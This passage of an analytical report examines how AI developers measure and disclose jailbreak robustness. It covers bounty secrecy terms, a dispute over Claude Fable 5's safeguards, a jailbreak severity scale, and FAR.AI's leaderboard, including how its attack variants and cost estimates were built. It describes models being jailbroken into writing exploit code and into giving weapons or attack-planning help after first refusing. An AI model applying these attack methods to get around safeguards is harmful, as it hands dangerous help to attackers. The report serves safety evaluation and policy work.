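| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty, by application | Covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications |
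| Google DeepMind | Outside the scope of its vulnerability program; feedback buttons in the product | No bounty for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of its bounty; an email address | No bounty for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its vulnerability program | No bounty for jailbreaks |

Google says jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so a disclosure program isn't the right tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and the only reply was automated. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices,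 gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

Secrecy agreements have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it could help someone cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but think the agreements go well beyond it. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the company fixed it, then published. A ban that continues after the fix mostly protects the company's reputation. Both authors have a stake in this, Gleave because FAR.AI tests models for developers and publishes its own findings. But the quoted terms don't depend on their interpretation, and Anthropic's cyber program, which it started on HackerOne after the dispute over Fable 5, shows that a developer can run a reporting channel without such terms. Barton-Cooper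 and Gleave attribute the contrast with the weapons bounty to outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is at least as severe.

The secrecy terms also affect the robustness figures. Anthropic decided which of the 113 reports in the first bounty counted, set aside the one that exploited the deployment flaw, and wrote the only public account. Nothing suggests that it judged unfairly, and it published much that was unflattering. But under terms like the current ones, a participant who thought a rejected report should have counted would need the company's permission to say so publicly.

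The secrecy agreements may also affect who takes part. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many Hacker News commenters objected to the secrecy terms, and one with relevant expertise wrote that signing "is a lot to ask." If the most capable attackers stay away, the testing hours a developer reports come from people less skilled than its real opponents, and the safeguard looks stronger than it is. A developer could check for this by comparing its bounty results with those of paid experts. Anthropic made such a comparison in its footnote about the two-stage system, and the experts found what the bounty participants had not.

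Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover only harmful outputs and full prompts, and that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also report to governments and other affected developers at any time. Companies would publish their standard for grading jailbreaks in enough detail for a specialist to apply it, and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics.

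In the longer term, they want an independent organization to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company and publish how many there were, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond, and most of them currently have no channel for jailbreak reports.

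## Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over its safeguards

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 being withdrawn from the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that use its models to defend software. Fable 5 went to the general public with what Anthropic called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

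### The suspension and the return

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a rule governments normally use to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

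According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

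Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so new releases would essentially stop if the government held all developers to this standard. In practice, the standard would require safeguards that nobody can bypass, which Anthropic suspects no developer can currently build. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

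Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, which makes some sense because classifiers matter less when only a short list of approved customers has access than when the general public does.

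### What the bypass showed

The report came from researchers at Amazon. In Anthropic's account, they used a prompting technique that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models and involved only routine defensive work.

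This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' output wouldn't have given an attacker much help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on a harder codebase where Fable 5 could find flaws that Haiku 4.5 could not. A tester could check this by trying the technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a test.

Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. On June 12, within hours of receiving the order, it wrote that the demonstration had identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not mention the exploit code until its June 30 account. The difference matters because Anthropic's rules treat finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits differently. In a post about Fable 5's classifiers after the model returned, Anthropic wrote that it allows some vulnerability finding,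 because defenders need it, but blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that rule, the safeguards should have blocked the code, even if a much weaker model could have written it. Anthropic could reply that demonstrating one simple flaw is very different from producing a working weapon.

The letter gave no reasons, but there is a reasonable case for the government's concern. Although the vulnerabilities in the report were minor, officials had learned of a bypass within three days of the launch, despite thousands of hours of red-teaming. They might have wondered what else people would find in the first month. To answer them, Anthropic would need to know how long the Amazon researchers had worked, what else they had tried, and whether the technique had failed on more dangerous requests. Neither of its June posts gives these details.

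Testing before the launch doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't break down this total, which combines testers who may have had very different skills and access. Anthropic had also received reports of other possible jailbreaks, which it describes as benign or minor. In July, FAR.AI's testers also found no universal jailbreak and put the cost of finding one above $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

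### The claim of "over 99%"

Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the behavior described in the Amazon report. When the classifier flags a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It adds that the model may give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

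Anthropic deserves some credit for limiting the claim to one technique. A careless reader could still take it for the strength of the whole safeguard, and it isn't even a complete description of how the classifier does against that technique:

| Test condition | What Anthropic disclosed about the 99% figure |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | Nothing about whether anyone adjusted the technique to the new classifier |
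| Query budget | Neither the number of cases nor the number of attempts per case |
| Turns allowed | Nothing |
| People or programs | People found the technique, but it is unclear who or what ran the test |
| Grading method | Whether the request was blocked, with no judge named for the replies that got through |

The first omission is the most important. The post doesn't say whether Anthropic's testers sent the same prompts again or spent days rewording the technique to get past the new classifier. Amazon's researchers designed the technique before that classifier existed, and Anthropic then built the classifier to stop it. Sending the same prompts again would be a static attack on a defense trained against that very attack, and the retests by Nasr and colleagues showed how little such a result can mean. A 99% block rate would be far more impressive against reworded attacks.

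The number of cases matters too. One miss in 200 cases and one miss in 2,000 would both give a block rate "over 99%," but the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.4% in the first case and only about 0.24% in the second. Even a precisely measured 1% miss rate wouldn't show whether an attacker could get through in 100 tries.

A miss may do little harm, though. If the model gives only harmless information in the cases the safeguards miss, as Anthropic says, nobody gains anything by trying 100 times. To support this claim, Anthropic would need to say who read those replies and how many there were. With a miss rate below 1%, one security expert could probably read them all in a day.

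In June 2026, outside researchers published more about their own test of Fable 5 than Anthropic did about its test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its abstract reports four families of automated attack, 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of attempts. The researchers had every apparent success judged a second time. The abstract shows that the study used only automated attacks, while Anthropic's sentence doesn't specify who or what ran its test.

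### What government testers checked

CAISI, the US government's testing center, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." Their judgment is more useful than the company's own opinion because CAISI had no product to sell. But the report of it comes from Anthropic and doesn't include the hours spent, the success rate or a description of the attacks. Anthropic's wording also doesn't show that CAISI tried to reproduce the 99% figure.

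The assessment also covers the safeguards that were in place when the government imposed the controls. If CAISI's researchers thought those safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the order probably didn't rest on their findings. One part of the government may have been judging the overall strength of the safeguards while another reacted to a single failure, and both judgments could be correct.

Anthropic has since promised the government more access. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will let designated officials test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. None of these commitments requires anyone to publish the results. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing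 tests* (2026), published on July 7, reported that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking what frontier models can do. Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of hacking ability, whose tasks may include real weaknesses, than for the number of hours testers spent attacking a safeguard.

### The safety margin and its cost

Security work is hard to police because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Fable 5's classifiers therefore sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic describes in detail:

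| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
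| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow; any blocks are mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a safety margin. A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the company sets it to allow only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

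Because of the margin, some jailbreaks reveal nothing dangerous. A user might reword a request that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution and get an answer. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and in its June 30 post it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in this group. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks, by contrast, unlock dangerous behavior.

A wide margin could therefore make a safeguard look weaker while making it stronger. The more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more chances people have to get one answered and report a bypass. Testers will find many successful attacks if they count every such answer, but may find none if they count only dangerous ones. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing separate block rates for requests in the margin and for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the 99% figure is for requests in the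 margin, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the classifiers block ransomware or sabotage.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say by how much. At launch, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the June 30 post doesn't update that figure. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the blocked requests, which is better for users than getting no answer.

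Defenders may lose useful help as well as time. The reported bypass amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws in a codebase, and Anthropic argues elsewhere that it is beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that other models could find anyway. The company agreed to block this way of getting such help as it worked to get the controls lifted. If the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic says, the new classifier made defenders worse off and protected nobody, but if the government was right to worry, the extra false alarms may be worth it. The published evidence doesn't settle the question, because it includes neither the increase in false alarms nor a test of what else the technique could get the model to do.

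### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

In the June 30 post, Anthropic said that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It had begun working on a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Soon afterward it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which applies only to hacking.

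The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
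| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or nearly so |

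Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might need an expert prompter and still be a huge help to a hacker. A jailbreak that helps only beginners scores lower on capability gain than one that speeds up experts. A technique that produces many supposed vulnerabilities, most of them wrong, also has a lower capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to sort them. For discoverability, SecurityBrief UK describes a middle grade for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

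The grader adds the four scores and looks up the level. If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability, then

final level ≥ level for (*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*), when *G* is above 0.

When *G* is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without that rule, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could get points on the other three axes and appear dangerous.

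The sum of the points sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but never lower. Adding up points can understate a serious problem. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, the finding is an emergency. Graders can also raise the level if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. The minimum also makes it harder for a developer to talk down an embarrassing result after scoring, though a developer can still argue during scoring that the capability gain is zero.

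One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, so jailbreaking a model to find it that month would have been serious. Jailbreaking a model to find it in the same way today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

This is a sensible way to measure harm, since attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak that only tells them what a free scanner would. But a CJS level then needs a date, just as a dollar cost does, and one company's score depends on its competitors. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 will fall, even though nobody has improved Fable 5. A government that relied on the scale could see most jailbreaks rated low-severity because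 dangerous help had become easy to get.

The severity rating of the Amazon bypass depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If Anthropic is right that widely available models could do everything in the report, the capability gain would be zero or close to it, and the jailbreak that led to the suspension could be rated CJS-0. The scale would have given both sides common terms, but they could still have disagreed about the exploit code and whether to score what the researchers had obtained or what the technique might obtain from a harder target.

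### Severity and difficulty

The severity scale measures how serious a known jailbreak is, whereas a robustness figure should measure how hard it is to find one. A safeguard that is harder to break can have a more severe jailbreak. For example, one safeguard might be broken within minutes by a trivial rewording that yields only something every competing model would answer. Another might withstand 2,000 hours of expert attack and then fail completely, with a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of cyberattacks.

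Discoverability comes closest to measuring difficulty, since a technique that takes months of specialist work scores 0. However, the score jumps to the maximum if somebody posts the technique online, even though the safeguard is no easier to break from scratch. That makes the score suitable for deciding how urgently to fix the problem, but the time spent finding the last jailbreak is a better guide to how long the next will take.

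If developers published the score on each axis, readers would learn something about two of the five test conditions. The score for ease of weaponization would give a rough idea of the query budget, because jailbreaks that need many retries score lower. The score for capability gain would show part of the grading method, since the grader has to judge how useful the output is and compare it with other tools. The scores wouldn't show what the attackers knew about the safeguard, how many turns they used, or whether they were people or programs. They also wouldn't include the judge's error rate.

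A list of scores would also leave out failed attempts. Three CJS-1 findings are reassuring after 10,000 hours of testing, but after ten hours they are a reason to keep looking. Anthropic said in a September system card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out high-severity ones if the card used this scale. Developers could fix much of this by publishing the hours of testing next to the findings, for example "one CJS-2 jailbreak in 3,000 expert hours, no CJS-3 or CJS-4." Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind for Constitutional Classifiers.

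### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, had proposed a jailbreak rating system in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The headline lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment as the criteria, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

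The clearest change is in who backs the proposal. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum was an industry-supported nonprofit with six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hadn't named Meta or OpenAI among the partners drafting its scale. The Forum had also set up a way for its members to share information, and a common severity scale would make that information easier to understand. Meserole's list didn't include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so a scale backed by the Forum wouldn't automatically apply to some of the models that determine how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

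Ferreira's headline also describes the framework as a rating system "for new AI models," although it grades jailbreaks. If buyers or officials make the same mistake and read a low severity score as a sign that a model is secure, a developer that had barely tested its safeguards could look as good as one that had tested them for months.

### Criticism of the scales

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems that security teams use for software flaws. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it in the next 30 days, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) helps an organization decide how to respond. Security teams have good reason to use separate systems, because a severe flaw that nobody exploits may be less urgent than a moderate one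 that criminals use every day.

The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood into one total, which Anthropic proposes to use to decide how it responds. Capability gain and breadth are about severity, while ease of weaponization and discoverability are closer to likelihood. Two jailbreaks with the same total could need different treatment. The developer may have time to build a careful fix for a powerful but secret jailbreak, while a weaker one that is spreading online needs a quick block. Publishing the four scores alongside the total would solve most of this problem.

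0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a severity score from 0 to 10 used by a bug bounty program for AI models. The score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how flexible it is across subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. None of Anthropic's four axes directly counts the number of companies affected, although a jailbreak that works on five companies' models is a bigger problem than one that works on a single model. 0DIN also publishes a passing mark for outputs. In one of its weapons tests, a reply must score at least 70% before a researcher can submit it for a bounty. Researchers can therefore tell in advance what will count as a success, which few developers make possible.

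Another concern is that developers usually grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies contest the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A public scale would help with the first complaint, because researchers could score a jailbreak independently and show where the developer's score differs, but it would do little about the others. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It set no comparable deadline for less severe jailbreaks in that post.

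Anthropic describes its scale as an early draft and accepts that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. It argues that companies and governments need a common way to communicate roughly how severe a finding is. That seems right, particularly after an order that, by Anthropic's account, came with no written evidence. But the scale would work better if someone other than the developer chose the baseline for capability gain, since a company whose model is at risk of suspension has a strong incentive to find that other models can do the same thing.

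## Independent tests and public rankings

A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has reasons to understate their severity. Outside testers have fewer such reasons, and they can run the same attacks on several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare. The most detailed public comparison is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, which covers flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published it in July 2026 together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it thinks every leading model should meet.

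### How FAR.AI ran its test

FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

FAR.AI tried the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are technical questions with almost no innocent use. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, drafted these questions, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The other half are less technical and openly harmful. The experts partly disagreed about the chemical and explosives questions, which overlap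 more with legitimate work. But when FAR.AI sent these requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, every model refused almost all of them.

Running every variant on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers narrowed the list in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

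A variant that passes all three stages in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak for that model. The first stage takes only 60,000 attempts per model and rejects few strong variants, since one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing. The judge's errors may exclude more, because at the average error rates FAR.AI measured, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to score it at 75%. The published counts are therefore probably too low.

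All the attacks were static. Each variant was one message, sometimes followed by a second that stayed the same whatever the model had replied. The researchers used each company's API, so the company's own filters could act, but they didn't test the models as agents. At least in the later stages, they set the models to reason at length before answering, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

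### Two weak models and two strong ones

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance helped more than FAR.AI's figure of roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks suggests, because the expert wrote only half as many variants. Per variant, the expert did 12 times better than chance on Grok 4.5 and 26 times better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok, so someone with the same experience would usually need to try only one or two.

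The expert's variants and the random ones tended to succeed most often for the same models and domains. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains. A developer could therefore use cheap random testing to find which domains need work before paying experts.

Biology was the best-defended domain. Random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on either of the weaker models, though this may partly be because the judge missed a third of successful biology attacks. The same judge detected ten expert-guided universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none on Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI probably strengthened Grok's biology safeguards. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

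### What a zero means on the leaderboard

By the rule for clean results, no successes in 1,000 random variants is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a space of over 100 million variants, that rate would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. This figure is rough because FAR.AI spread its random draws evenly across the 23 main techniques rather than across the whole space. The 500 expert-guided variants are better evidence. They produced 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, so the attacks work on some models. But one person wrote them all from the same building blocks, so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent trials.

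A larger gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, because running them for every variant and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. Leaving them out therefore overstates the robustness of the models at the top of the ranking more than that of the models at the bottom.

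Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute developed one of the excluded methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past Anthropic's classifier in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The institute's experts adapt their attacks and have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI was looking for weaknesses that are easier to find.

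People can also respond to a refusal in ways that a script can't. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Brinsa is a consultant reporting the tests secondhand, and four tests can't show how often this happens. Still, they suggest that a determined person can get harmful help from products in the same families as the two strongest models in FAR.AI's tests.

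A count of zero universal jailbreaks also leaves out partial failures. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests in every domain doesn't count as universal, and neither does one that reliably unlocks a single dangerous task. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, two weeks after the model returned with its new classifier. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June was narrow, so it would not have changed the score even if it had still worked.

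FAR.AI's Minimal Standard takes account of most of this. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get actionable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says that failing proves a model's security is behind the best available, because other developers already use defenses that would stop these attacks, but that passing doesn't prove a model is secure. This is a sensible way to use static attacks, but it will be harder to maintain if governments require the standard for public contracts, as FAR.AI suggests, because vendors will then advertise a pass as a certificate of security.

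### What the dollar figure measures

FAR.AI calculates cost in two ways. It got the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the money spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These averages imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The second calculation imagines an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker picks variants at random, tries each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on up to 103 requests to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is

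*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *D*,

where *c* is the average price of an attempt and *s* is the share of variants that pass the eight-request screen. *V* is the number of variants tested, and *W* is the number expected to pass both steps. *D* is at least 1 and raises the cost when the working variants are near copies of each other, since ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated ideas.

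Suppose an attempt costs five cents and 10% of variants pass the screen. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average, which cost about 88 cents. If 20 in 1,000 variants work, finding one takes about 50 variants, or $44. If *D* is 2, the cost doubles to about $88.

FAR.AI's estimates by domain depend heavily on whether the attacker screens first:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
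|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, screening first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

FAR.AI labels a safeguard weak if it costs less than $500 to break and strong if it costs more than $5,000. The same Gemini cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who screens and strong against one who doesn't. Oddly, requiring a jailbreak to work on more of the requests lowers the estimated cost, because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer attempts. But Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the cost estimates.

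When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, as with the strongest models, it sets *W* to about 3, following the rule for clean results, and reports the cost as a lower bound. The bound is therefore proportional to the number of variants tested. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many variants and still found nothing, it would have reported over $142,000 instead of over $14,200. The bound is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it mostly reflects the size of the test.

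The bound also applies to the average cost of random search. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try, and a skilled one wouldn't search at random. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker who already has its software, and are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices. The formula leaves out the cost of building that software and the risk of losing an account. Even so, $14,200 is less than half the novice's maximum budget of $30,000 in the UK institute's example safety case.

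### Three other public tests

In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a public red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Participants don't know which model they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from such contests to rank 54 models by how well they resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Its main figure is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

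GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. At Astra's 1.4%, the share of chemical weapons requests that succeed within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how the breaks are spread across requests.

The meaning of "attempt" can also differ between tests. In the tracker's tests, which include attacks over several turns, one attempt may be a whole conversation. In the Arena, an attempt is one user message. In the November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break, while 26% of participants succeeded at least once. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, so many probably reused a method that worked, and the rate per message counts those repeats along with new jailbreaks.

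On December 1, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which it describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The score rewards models for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open models on its own computers without separate safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them that way.

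MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, compares models' unsafe replies with and without an attack, as it did in a test of eight open models. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks by how they manipulate the model, so that a developer can see which kind succeeded. The benchmark does not cover attacks that develop over several turns.

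| Test | Main figure | Attacks | What the main figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 1,500 static variants | Adaptive attacks, narrow jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan | Chance of a break within one attempt | Attacks over one or several turns, many from contests | Success over many attempts |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Public test sets and common techniques | Which of the two rates changed |
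| MLCommons | Unsafe replies with and without an attack | One message, from a classified set of techniques | Conversations |

Test results can differ on which subjects are best protected. Biology was the strongest domain for the weaker models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but in Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all broke more often on biological requests than on chemical ones. These models are newer, which could explain the difference. The cause could also be FAR.AI's judge, which misses more successful attacks in biology than in chemistry, or FAR.AI's threshold. A model that complies with many weak attacks a few percent of the time would score badly with Gray Swan and perfectly with FAR.AI.

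Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a closer comparison, because He and colleagues also attacked it in their study of equal call budgets:

| Test of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attempts per request | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, random variations of a prompt | Up to 20 | 2% |
| He and colleagues, best of four existing attacks | Up to 20 | 54% |
| FAR.AI, each of 231 expert-guided variants | 1, sometimes with a follow-up | At least 75% in one or more domains |

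FAR.AI's variants probably did better mostly because its expert combined several techniques, while He and colleagues ran published attacks as they were. The query budget can't explain the difference, since He and colleagues allowed up to 20 times as many attempts. FAR.AI also counted a variant if it reached 75% in its best domain, while He and colleagues reported success across their whole set of requests. The requests and judges differed too. A reader could therefore cite 2% to praise Gemini 3.1 Pro or 231 universal jailbreaks to criticize it.

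### Kimi K3.1 Pro, before and after one fixed attack

The leaderboard covers only models that companies host themselves. On October 24, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

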